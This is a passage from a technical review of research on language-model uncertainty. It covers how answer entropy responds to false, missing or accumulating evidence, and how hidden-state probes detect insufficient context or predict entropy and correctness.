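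Zhou and colleagues treat these raw scores, called logits, as amounts of evidence and calculate token-level epistemic uncertainty from the K highest scores as

K / Σ(score + 1)

so higher scores mean lower uncertainty. This quantity is not entropy. Adding 10 to every score would lower it but leave all the probabilities, and therefore the entropy, unchanged. In the example, however, the probabilities became more concentrated too. The top token led the next one by 4.75 points without text and by 13.24 with the false claim. After softmax, this means that it went from about 116 times as likely as the runner-up to more than 500,000 times.

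Their main experiment used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one passage, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-12B and the Arabic-focused Fanar1-9b then answered each question 15 times without text, with the correct passage and with the false one. Success rates were widely spread without text, but clustered near 1 with the correct passage and near 0 with the false one.

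Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong after reading a false one. With the false passage, the uncertainty scores of all three models clustered more tightly, and Qwen's and Gemma's also clearly fell. Gemma's fell the most, while Fanar's average changed only a little. A model that noticed the contradiction should have become less certain.

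These results show that false text can make a model answer wrongly without raising its token-level uncertainty, but they are weaker evidence about answer entropy. The analysis includes only questions that the model always answered wrongly after reading the false passage. It leaves out questions where the model kept its original answer and those where it gave a mix of right and wrong answers, and entropy would be most likely to rise in the mixed cases. The uncertainty score averages over the most certain tokens in each answer, which may not be the ones that state the false fact. A success rate of 0 could also mean either 15 different wrong answers or the same wrong answer 15 times.

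The tests by Soudani and colleagues come closer, because they measured semantic entropy and found that it fell on average even when a retrieved document changed a right answer to a wrong one. But they did not plant a false claim. Some of their retrievers returned useful documents and one was designed to return irrelevant ones, so a wrong answer could come from the model misreading a useful document or being distracted by an irrelevant one.

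*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict: text that contradicts what the model learned in training, passages that contradict one another, and contradictions within what the model learned. Each might produce high entropy, depending on whether the model divides its answers between the conflicting claims or consistently follows one source.

Whether a model favors the passage or its memory depends partly on how believable the passage is. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models follow their memory more often when the passage is less plausible. On tasks where the model was supposed to rely on the passage, every model was less accurate when the passage contradicted its memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, with accuracy about 31 percentage points lower for implausible contradictory passages than for passages with no contradiction. These results are for accuracy,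 not entropy. If the preference shifts gradually as a passage becomes less plausible, entropy on a given question should be highest at intermediate plausibility and low for both convincing and absurd falsehoods.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) measured entropy when facts in a model's own memory conflicted. It compared a version of GPT2-XL, an older 48-layer model, that had learned contradictory facts about people with one that had not. At each layer, it applied the model's final output step to the hidden state to see which next token that state would predict. Next-token entropy fell similarly in both versions through the middle layers and diverged only at layer 40. The authors suggest that the model settles on a prediction early and that the conflicting knowledge takes effect only in the last layers.

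None of these experiments measured how answer entropy changes when the prompt contains a true passage, a false one or both. Van Buuren's procedure could test this with little change beyond replacing its shortened passages with the rewritten ones from Zhou and colleagues.

### Hints that accumulate

People often give models information in stages. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with guessing games in which each turn reveals another hint. In one game, the model must name a city. The hints might be, in order, that the city is in Asia, is inland, has a tropical climate, and is in Southeast Asia. The answer is Bogor, in Indonesia. The model guesses after every hint, and the researchers record how confident it is.

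The researchers ran the city game with 223 cities, a version of twenty questions with 226 things to guess, and two sets of quiz questions whose clues get easier. They fixed the conversations in advance, so the models didn't choose what to ask. They kept only games that another model had solved and where that model had judged that no other answer fitted. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

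Confidence should rise as useful hints arrive. To test whether it does, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of turns in a game. It equals 1 if confidence is always higher on the later turn, 0 if there is no overall trend, and −1 if confidence always falls. They also calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each stage of the game. The results below are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the city game, where it guessed correctly 19% of the time.

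| Confidence measure | Kendall's τ | Gap from accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Number the model states when asked | 0.17 | 66 |
| Share of samples that match the guess | 0.03 | 57 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the guess is right | 0.03 | 80 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the hints leave only this answer | 0.82 | 5 |

The measure in the second row, which is close to sampling confidence, showed almost no upward trend even though the hints steadily ruled out cities. This may be because the model's guess keeps changing. A model told only that a city is in Asia might name Tokyo nearly every time. If it is also told that the city is inland and tropical, it must rule out Tokyo and may then divide its answers among several less familiar places. Its answers then agree less often, although it has better evidence.

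Other results fit this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues tracked the share of samples that named the correct city, regardless of the model's current guess, τ rose to 0.63. So the hints were moving the model toward the correct answer even though agreement with its current guess barely changed. A deployed system couldn't track that share because it would need to know the correct answer.

Part of the low score may also come from how they calculate τ. A pair of turns with equal confidence counts as neither a rise nor a fall but still counts in the total, which pulls τ toward 0. Confidence measured as a share of 20 samples can take only 21 values, so it produces more ties than a probability does.

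The last row of the table is a new measure that Zhang and colleagues call P(sufficient). The model is given its own guess and must judge whether the information so far makes that guess the only correct answer, so a lucky guess can get a low score. P(sufficient) usually rose most steadily of the measures, and in the city game it was by far the best calibrated for the larger Llama model. On the quiz questions, the share of matching samples was usually better calibrated.

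A measure might rise only because the conversation is getting longer. To check, the researchers replaced one real hint with an empty exchange, such as the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes." With the larger Llama model in the city game, the share of matching samples rose only from 52% to 53% after the empty exchange but reached 72% after the real hint. P(sufficient) fell from 14% to 3% after the empty exchange and rose to 28% after the real hint.

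An empty exchange removes no evidence, so a score that tracked evidence alone would have stayed at 14% instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take this fall as a sign that P(sufficient) tracks evidence. Among the worse exceptions, a real hint in the city game lowered P(sufficient) from 65% to 52% with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The layout of the hints also affected P(sufficient). When the researchers condensed all the hints into a single summary, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, but P(sufficient) fell from 63% to 13% for the smaller Qwen model in twenty questions. The share of matching samples was more stable.

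Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in one answer at a time and left the spread of answers to later work. Their study is still relevant to entropy, because the share of matching samples and entropy both come from the same kind of repeated sampling. If that share can stay flat as hints accumulate, entropy probably won't fall steadily either.

### Adding solved examples

The prompt for a mathematics problem normally contains all the facts needed to solve it, but the model may not know how to use them. Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkRetrieve*, supply worked examples to help with this. Their system lets a model reason for a while, asks it for a provisional answer, uses that answer to find a similar solved problem, and inserts that problem's solution into the model's reasoning before the model continues. They compared this with a method that only tells the model to keep thinking.

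The experiments measured entropy on difficult problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Each method had the same limit of about 8,000 tokens per problem.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy | Problems with every sample correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep thinking | 1.51 | 33% | 15% |
| Insert solved examples | 0.96 | 47% | 25% |

Entropy was 0.55 nats lower with the examples. Singh and colleagues measured it by fixing the model's reasoning and sampling only the final answer several times. Van Buuren starts each sample again from the prompt, so his measure also captures differences between answers that come from different reasoning. The two studies' values in nats are therefore not comparable.

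The result shows that text can reduce the spread of answers without supplying a missing fact. The fall from 1.51 to 0.96 does not by itself show whether the model received new information or better instructions for using what it already had.

It's less clear that the relevance of the examples caused the fall in entropy. Singh and colleagues also tested a version that inserted random solved problems, but they report only its accuracy. On the 2025 questions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the same model scored 22% when told to keep thinking, 28% with random examples and 36% with relevant ones. Random examples produced part of the gain in accuracy, so they may also have produced part of the fall in entropy.

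The paper gives two accounts of what happens when an example is misleading. In its limitations section, it warns that a similar problem with a crucial difference can make the model confident in a wrong answer, which implies low entropy. In its appendix, it reports that answers remain spread out when an example is unhelpful or misleading. Both accounts could be true of different problems, and the first may be more likely when the example looks convincing, but the paper does not measure the two cases separately.

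### Context length and next-token entropy

Other experiments plot entropy against the amount of text in the prompt, and their graphs look much like van Buuren's. In *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Shim (2025) gave three models passages of 3 to 600 tokens from well-known books and calculated the entropy of the next token. He averaged this over 1,000 passages for each length and called the result an entropy decay curve. (His main curves divide each average by the entropy of the model's combined predictions, to allow for differences in how varied those predictions are.)

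With Llama 3.3, a model with about 70 billion parameters, the average fell from 11.6 bits after 3 tokens to 0.12 bits after 600 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and from 11.6 to 1.5 bits for Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. One bit is 0.69 nats. Shim argues that the near-zero value for *Alice* is a sign that the model memorized the book in training.

These curves do not measure the effect of evidence on an answer. The passages contain no question, and the experiment does not control whether a needed fact is present. A longer passage makes the next word easier to predict for many reasons, including grammar, repeated names and the writer's style. A model can predict with near certainty that the next word is "the" and still be unable to identify the winner of a football game.

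The *Alice* result has a parallel in van Buuren's memorized questions. In both cases the model is certain because of its training and would stay certain if someone removed text that a reader would need.

### Which changes entropy follows

Changing the evidence changes entropy only when it affects how often the model gives each answer. Removing a needed passage often has this effect when the model has no settled guess to fall back on, as with the 175 uncertain questions in van Buuren's sample. His results, which cover one model and short factual answers, support a rise in entropy on average but don't establish that the rise is proportional to the evidence lost.

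Entropy does not reveal that evidence is missing when the model falls back on a fixed answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. It can also fail to reveal that evidence is false, because a convincing falsehood may concentrate the answers as much as the truth does. Entropy can rise when a good hint rules out a wrong answer the model often gave, even though the model is now closer to the truth. How entropy responds when sources openly contradict each other is largely untested.

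Comparing the answers themselves can reveal some effects of evidence that entropy misses. Adding the paragraph changed the model's expansion of "AFC", although entropy was 0 with and without it. This comparison requires the right paragraph, so a system can't use it to warn a user whose search never found that paragraph.

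## Probes that detect missing evidence before the answer

Sampled answers can agree even when the supporting text is missing, as they did when GPT-4o mini expanded "AFC" incorrectly. The hidden states might still differ when evidence is missing, so researchers have trained probes to tell prompts with enough evidence from prompts without it. A probe could also score well by picking up simpler cues, such as length or wording, so researchers need to rule these out before concluding that it detects missing evidence.

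### Unanswerable questions that models answered anyway

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work with three datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions whose answers aren't in the accompanying paragraph. For Natural Questions, the researchers paired some questions with a similar paragraph that came from the right article but didn't contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several facts, and in the unanswerable ones a similar paragraph replaced at least one needed paragraph.

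The researchers tested Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML, which have 11 to 30 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, the models usually answered the unanswerable questions. The researchers then trained a linear probe for each model and dataset on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples, using the final-layer hidden state for the first generated token. They describe this state as coming after the model encodes the question and before it produces the answer, so it is roughly equivalent to the state at the end of the prompt.

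They scored both the probes and the models' replies with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the method flags). Unlike AUROC, F1 has no fixed value for guessing, so the last column below gives the score for flagging every question, which follows from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set. The other columns give the range across the three models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

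| Dataset | Model's replies, ordinary prompt | Model's replies, with hint | Probe, ordinary prompt | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

On SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the probes did much better than both the ordinary replies and flagging every question. The Natural Questions result is less impressive than it looks because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable.

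The hint told the model what to reply if it couldn't answer the question. With it, Flan-T5's replies identified unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 slightly better than its probe did, scoring 91.5 against 89.9. On MuSiQue, the probes still scored higher than the replies, by 21 points for OPT-IML. The hint also lowered exact-match accuracy on answerable questions by about 7% on average.

Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well. Slobodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect answerability in general, because the scores were well above those of probes trained on the models' first layer. But the first-layer probes were easy to beat, since they scored only 15 to 48, less than flagging every question would score.

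### Erasing the difference

The researchers tested whether Flan-UL2 uses the information its probe detects by altering the model's hidden states while it answered SQuAD 2.0 questions. They calculated a projection that changes the states as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from separating answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied it to the final layer at the first step of generation.

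Erasing this information lowered the F1 of the model's replies from 50.1 to 31.2. F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7 in a variant of the test that gave the model credit if any of its three candidate answers stated that the question was unanswerable. The information therefore affects whether the model declines to answer.

This result does not show that the model judges answerability and acts on the judgment. The final-layer state directly determines the scores for the next token, so removing a difference there can make a word like "unanswerable" less likely whatever happened in earlier layers. The projection also did some general damage, lowering exact-match accuracy on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%. Erasing an unrelated direction would show how much of the fall in F1 comes from such damage. Later experiments test the model's use of the information more directly by pushing hidden states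 along an "unanswerability direction" or splitting them into simpler parts with sparse autoencoders.

### Picking out the helpful chunk

In a long prompt, usually only a few passages matter. *END* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to find them. The method, Early Noise Dropping, splits the input into chunks and runs each one through the first layers of the model with the question attached. At layer 13, a probe scores the chunk from the hidden state of the last token. The method then joins the top 30% of chunks, and the model answers from those alone.

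The researchers tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and an invented task about passwords. The probe kept the helpful chunk in 92 to 100% of cases, compared with the 30% expected from keeping chunks at random.

Two controls help explain this result. In one, the researchers kept each model's learned word vectors but replaced the weights in its layers with random ones. The probe's F1 was then 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for the trained models. If half the test chunks were helpful, calling every chunk helpful would score 0.67, so the probe apparently learned little from the random networks and relies on the layers' trained weights.

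The other control removed the question from the prompt. The share of helpful chunks the probe kept fell to 25 to 36%, or about chance. The unfamiliar format may have contributed, since the probe was not trained on prompts without a question. But moving the question in front of the text also changed the format, and the probe still kept 68 to 98% of the helpful chunks. It seems to respond to how the text relates to the question, not just to the text itself.

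Better filtering did not always produce better answers. In the hardest version of the password task, the prompt asks for the password to Jack's green wooden Benz phone, and the distractors give passwords for items that match on four of the five details. The filter raised Llama 3's accuracy from 7% to 68%. The probe kept the right chunk 99% of the time, so the remaining errors presumably occurred because it also kept some distractors. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the filter improved five of the nine scores and lowered four, with changes between −4.2 and +3.7 points.

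A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave similar results and also performed best between layers 10 and 15, although that model has 80 layers. A probe trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA, or the reverse, kept about 90% of the helpful chunks, but Jin and colleagues describe this transfer as somewhat unstable.

Scoring chunks separately makes sense when one chunk contains the whole answer. If a question needs two chunks, each is helpful but not sufficient alone, so a probe that detects helpful chunks doesn't show whether the model has all the evidence it needs.

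### Stopping once there is enough text

The system in *Knowing When to Stop* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reads a document from the beginning, 10% at a time. After each step, classifiers estimate whether the text so far is enough to answer the question. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the model stops reading and answers. It stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't need to reread anything.

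To train the classifiers, the researchers labeled a portion of text sufficient if it included the last word of the passage known to contain the required information. An attention block consists of many heads that each gather information separately, and the researchers trained one probe on the output of each head rather than on the full hidden state. They then picked the five heads with the highest F1, trained further classifiers on them, and averaged the estimates of the best four classifiers.

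The experiments used four models and six datasets covering reading questions, code and retrieval of stored values. The table compares using the classifiers with asking the model whether it has enough information. The accuracy figures are for answers to the questions.

| Model | F1, asking the model | F1, classifiers | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | 52.6 | 88.3 | 14.2% | 13.9% |
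| Ministral, 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 | 37.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 78.3 | 87.2 | 44.0% | 46.3% |
| LLaMA 3.3, 70B | 83.1 | 91.1 | 56.1% | 59.5% |

On average, the models read about three quarters of the text (a 1.33-fold reduction), and accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.2%. The paper's headline gain of 3.4% is relative; the absolute gain is 1.3 percentage points. When the researchers extended the documents to about 40,000 tokens, the models read 79% of the text and accuracy rose from 30.3% to 30.8%. On these longer documents, early stopping cut the average time per question from 9.0 to 8.1 seconds.

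The classifiers' advantage over simply asking the model shrank from 36 points for the smallest model to 8 for the largest. Slobodkin and colleagues similarly found that a hint closed most of the gap. So a large gap between a probe and a model's own report may partly reflect a small model or an unhelpful prompt.

The task is also easier than it seems because longer portions are more likely to include the required passage. These passages were spread evenly through the documents, so a portion containing the first 80% of a document is sufficient about 80% of the time. A rule that ignored the content and labeled every portion of 40% or more sufficient would have an F1 of about 78. The classifiers don't have access to how much of the document remains, but if documents have similar lengths, the length of the portion is a good indication. Their scores of 87 to 91 are therefore best compared with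 78.

If the classifiers never label the text sufficient, the model reads the whole document and answers anyway. The system saves reading time but gives no warning when the document lacks the answer.

### The same question with four different contexts

A fairer test of whether hidden states reflect missing evidence would keep the question and the amount of text roughly constant and change only the evidence. Uyar, in *Binary Context Sufficiency in Hidden States*, a self-published manuscript, does this with 2,006 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires a fact from one paragraph to find the relevant fact in another. Every question appears with four versions of the context, each four paragraphs long:

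- both supporting paragraphs, with easy distractors;
- both supporting paragraphs, with harder distractors;
- one supporting paragraph, with a distractor in place of the other;
- one supporting paragraph, with a similar but misleading paragraph in place of the other.

The first two versions count as sufficient and the last two as insufficient. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two short reasoning steps before its answer. Uyar trained linear probes at the end of the prompt and of each step, chose the layers using separate validation questions, and kept all four versions of a question on the same side of the split. The main score covers only questions that the model couldn't answer closed-book, so that memorized facts don't interfere.

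The table gives the AUROC for telling sufficient from insufficient context.

| Method | All answers | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at prompt end | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| Probe after two reasoning steps | 0.952 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Word overlap | 0.815 | — | — |
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.809 | 0.768 | 0.769 |
| Asking the model if the context is sufficient | 0.735 | — | — |
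| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.592 | — | — |
| Model's self-assessment from the question alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last row must be 0.500, because a method that uses only the question gives the same score to all four versions. The word-overlap method uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. It did better than the model's own report, which means much of the difference between sufficient and insufficient contexts can be detected from the words alone. The probe at the end of the prompt did better than both.

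The columns for correct and wrong answers show whether the probe detects sufficient context or only predicts whether the model will answer correctly. A probe that only predicted correctness should do poorly within either group, but this one scored above 0.95 in both. Whether the model was right also often didn't match whether its context was sufficient. On the test questions, including those it could answer closed-book, the model was right 87 times with insufficient context and wrong 368 times with sufficient context. The score of 0.979 for correct answers is therefore based on at most 87 insufficient examples, and is less certain than the main result.

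The comparison with the model's own report is less even, because the probe learned from the labeled contexts of 1,242 questions and the report required no training. If the report was only "sufficient" or "insufficient", it also couldn't rank contexts within each group, which tends to lower AUROC.

Uyar also repeated the experiment without the paragraph titles, which might have revealed the label. The prompt-end probe's score fell only from 0.958 to 0.949, while the score for word overlap fell from 0.815 to 0.762.

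Detection did not improve after the model wrote reasoning steps. The probe after two steps scored slightly lower than the one at the end of the prompt, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The signal the probe detects is already present once the model has read the prompt.

### Missing text, misleading text and a second model

The study's original goal was to distinguish three kinds of context: sufficient, missing a paragraph, and misleading. The probe largely failed to separate the last two. After two reasoning steps, its AUROC was 0.505 (95% interval 0.477 to 0.532), effectively no better than chance. At the end of the prompt, its AUROC was 0.576, about the same as word overlap at 0.580. Asking the model gave 0.482.

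A system can search again when it detects that a paragraph is missing, but if a paragraph is misleading, the system should also remove or discount it. Uyar's probe gives no basis for choosing between these responses. However, both kinds of context lack the same fact, so a probe for sufficiency doesn't need to separate them. The two kinds of replacement paragraph may also resemble each other, since any distractor about a related subject can mislead.

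The replication with another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length, was also disappointing. The hidden-state probe after two steps scored 0.803, and the one at the end of the prompt scored 0.804. Neither did better than word overlap, which requires no language model and scored 0.806.

The original prompt format failed on all of the first seven DeepSeek questions, so Uyar changed the format and took the first two sentences of the model's reasoning as its two steps. These changes make the two experiments hard to compare. The lower score at the end of the prompt might come from the new format or from differences between the models, but not from how the reasoning was divided, because the reasoning comes after that point. DeepSeek answered correctly only three times in the main test subset, too few to repeat the analysis of correct answers.

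### Whether the probe detects evidence or a candidate answer

Uyar required that the insufficient contexts never contain the correct answer, in either the titles or the text. This prevents the model from copying an answer it has no grounds for. But sufficient contexts normally contain the answer's words, so the presence of those words almost always coincides with sufficiency.

Suppose the question is which city a film's director was born in. One paragraph names the director, and another says she was born in Leeds. Removing the second paragraph removes both necessary evidence and any mention of the answer. Removing the first instead leaves Leeds in the context, but a reader can't tell that the woman born there directed the film. Uyar's rule excludes this second kind of context, although it is also insufficient. A probe could therefore score well by checking only whether the text offered a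 likely city, without detecting whether the evidence was complete.

The probe is unlikely to be merely detecting whether the context names a city. Each question contributes one missing and one misleading context, so the overall AUROC of 0.958 is the average of the scores against the two kinds. Even if the probe separated every missing context perfectly, it must have scored at least 0.916 against the misleading ones. If the misleading paragraphs often named another city, a simple check for cities would have failed on them. It is unclear how often they did, since Uyar chose them for their overlap with the original rather than for offering a rival answer.

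The password task from Jin and colleagues gives some further evidence. Every hard distractor contains a password, so the probe can't identify the right chunk just by detecting one, yet it almost always kept that chunk. However, keeping the top 30% also lets through several wrong chunks, and matching five details is simpler than connecting facts from two paragraphs. A more direct test would be to retrain or reapply Uyar's probe on contexts that contain the answer but lack the paragraph linking it to the question.

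### Larger models and refusals

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) provide related evidence from larger models: Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next (80 billion). They took 200 questions from each of four datasets and gave the models no document, a relevant one, a distracting one on a similar subject, or a random one retrieved for another question. Then they compared the hidden states at the end of the prompt. They didn't train a probe to separate sufficient from insufficient text, so the study doesn't replicate Uyar's experiment.

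Random documents moved the final-layer states furthest from those for the question alone. The models also tended to decline to answer when the states had moved far. On TriviaQA questions that Gemma could answer without a document, it declined 97.6% of the time when given a random document and 61.8% when given a distracting one. The base version of Gemma, which had not been trained to follow instructions, declined less than 5% of the time in both cases, and random documents hardly moved its states.

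The state at the end of the prompt already reflects the coming reply, so a probe trained on such a model might succeed by detecting an upcoming refusal, which the user would see anyway. This explanation fits Uyar's results less well, because those prompts asked for two reasoning steps before any answer.

Yeh and Li also report that relevant and distracting documents produce states that remain partly mixed even in the final layer. This seems to conflict with the high scores of Jin and colleagues' probe on hard distractors, but Yeh and Li base the claim on plots that reduce each state from several thousand numbers to two, which can hide differences that a probe would find. For example, relevant documents barely changed the states in these plots compared with having no document, yet a linear probe in the paper's appendix separated those two conditions with high accuracy. Yeh and Li probed five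 pairs of conditions, but they didn't probe relevant against distracting documents in the final layer, the pair that matters most for detecting missing evidence.

The easier comparisons are weak tests of whether probes detect missing evidence. Probes separated prompts with no document from prompts with a random one at 97 to 100% accuracy, but the added document makes a prompt longer, and length alone might be enough to tell them apart.

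### Strength of evidence outside the prompt

A sentence can also have strong or weak support from research that isn't in the prompt. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether hidden states reflect this support. The study used 22 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and short medical claims such as the finding of a clinical trial. Of these claims, 20,611 had evidence graded as high, moderate, low or very low in strength. A probe read the hidden state at the last token of each claim, and each model was also asked to state the grade.

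The probes' median AUROC was 0.718, averaged over the four grades. The scores were no better for larger models. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model had the highest score (0.757) and the 14-billion-parameter model the lowest (0.704).

The probes assigned the correct grade to about 47% of claims, while the models' stated grades were correct about 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. Tayebi Arasteh reports an average gap of 25 percentage points, or 27 when the prompt included examples, and concludes that the models carry information that they don't express. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would be correct 48.5% of the time, more often than the typical probe. The probes learned from their training data how common each grade was, which the models had no way to learn.

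Rank correlation, which measures whether a method puts claims in the right order, is a fairer comparison because a method can't score well just by favoring the most common grade. It was 0.34 for the probes, −0.03 for the grades the models stated without examples, and 0.08 for the grades they stated with examples. So the probes did detect an ordering that was absent from the models' replies.

But the models may have had little chance of reproducing that ordering. About 96% of the graded claims came from one automated database of trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's risk-of-bias score ranked within the collection. A model that sees only one sentence can't know that ranking, and the sentence may not mention how the trial was run.

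Further tests suggest that the probe mostly picked up vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 0.789, higher than the probe's score for any of the 22 models. Adding the hidden states to this classifier made its results worse. When the probe was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.520. In Uyar's main experiment, by contrast, the probe clearly beat word overlap.

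The grade signal did not simply track truth. On a set of claims chosen so that grade and truth were unrelated, the direction that best tracked the grade scored only 0.504 at predicting truth. But the grade itself was almost perfectly readable in that set (0.999), probably because claims with different grades came from different sources.

Tayebi Arasteh also shifted the hidden states of six models along the grade direction to see whether the models would express more or less certainty. The effect was no larger than with a random direction. In a practical test, a probe trained to flag claims with low or very low grades reached a median AUROC of 0.692. A plain text classifier did about as well, so a system that checks medical claims this way would gain little from access to the model's hidden states.

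## Probes that predict answer entropy and correctness before the answer

Uyar's probe could distinguish complete from incomplete evidence even when the answers being compared were all correct or all wrong. But a user usually wants to know whether an answer will be right. Other researchers have therefore trained probes to predict how much a model's answers vary or whether an answer is correct. They have to collect answers to make the training labels, but the finished probe can make its prediction from the prompt alone.

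### Training a probe on answer entropy

Measuring semantic entropy multiplies the cost of a question by five to ten, because the model has to answer it that many times. Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes to avoid this cost. They train a probe as follows:

1. Give the model a question and save its hidden state at the end of the prompt.
2. Sample ten answers to the same question, group them by meaning and calculate their semantic entropy.
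3. Label the question "high" or "low" according to whether its entropy exceeds a threshold.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

The threshold in step 3 minimizes the total squared distance between each question's entropy and its group's average. For five questions with entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.75 and 2.30 nats, it would fall between 0.33 and 1.75. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass over the prompt and no sampled answers. The labels don't require reference answers, so a researcher could train the probe on questions that nobody has graded.

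The main experiments used closed-book questions from four datasets and four models, from Phi-3 Mini to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Kossen and colleagues also trained probes on the last token of the finished answer, which told high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They describe the scores for probes at the end of the prompt as slightly lower and show them only in graphs. So most of what the probe detects is available before the model writes anything.

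One of the highest scores came from the probe for the smallest Llama model on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. The probe did very well even in the early layers. Kossen and colleagues think it only had to recognize yes/no questions. BioASQ contains many of these, and they tend to have low semantic entropy because only two meanings are possible.

### What happens when supporting text is added

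TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, comes with supporting passages, which Kossen and colleagues left out of their main experiments. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, they added the passages to the prompts and applied a probe trained only on prompts without them.

| | Without passage | With passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26% | 78% |
| Average semantic entropy (nats) | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| Probe's estimate that entropy is high | Mostly near 0.9 | Clearly lower |

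The probe's estimate fell along with the measured entropy, as it should if it tracks entropy and not just the topic of the question. But this test used the hidden state after the answer, so it doesn't show that a probe at the end of the prompt would respond the same way. The 26% accuracy is also odd, since the paper elsewhere reports 64.8% for the same model on the same dataset without passages. The two figures may come from different prompts.

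The test also lacks a comparison with irrelevant text. Adding a passage from another question would show how much of the fall comes from the evidence rather than the longer prompt.

### Using predicted entropy to find wrong answers

Kossen and colleagues compared their entropy probes with accuracy probes, which they trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, both kinds predicted errors about equally well. On datasets the probes had not seen, the entropy probes scored 2 to 11 AUROC points higher, depending on the model. For short answers, these comparisons again used the hidden state after the answer.

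A probe trained on entropy predicts errors better than one trained on correctness. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world and on reference answers that are sometimes wrong. They also suggest that a probe trained on correctness can learn shortcuts that work for only one dataset, such as recognizing a subject on which the model does badly. Sampling ten answers and measuring their semantic entropy directly predicted errors better than either probe.

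The method was an early attempt to measure a model's uncertainty about a question before it answers. Chen and colleagues, who cite it as one of the few such attempts before their own, aimed to avoid training. Most of the other later studies kept the training but used correctness as the label.

### A direction for correctness

The simplest of these probes comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They save the hidden state at the end of each question, let the model answer, and average the states separately for correct and incorrect answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

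w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect)

To score a new question, they subtract the midpoint of the two averages from its hidden state and measure how far the result lies along w. A high score means that the state resembles those that came before correct answers. The method has no other weights to fit, and fitting it on about 2,560 questions gave the same performance as fitting it on nearly 50,000.

They used TriviaQA to find the direction for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on other datasets without retraining. For comparison, they trained a classifier on OpenAI embeddings of the TriviaQA question text. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

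| Test questions | Direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| When a notable person was born | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
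| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier did better for five of the six models, so the wording of a question reveals much of what the probe detects. On cities and birth years, the direction did better for every model, which is good evidence that it contains information about the model that the wording doesn't reveal. But the text classifier did better for Qwen 2.5 on Olympic events, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence predicted its success at simple arithmetic better (0.91) than the direction did (0.84).

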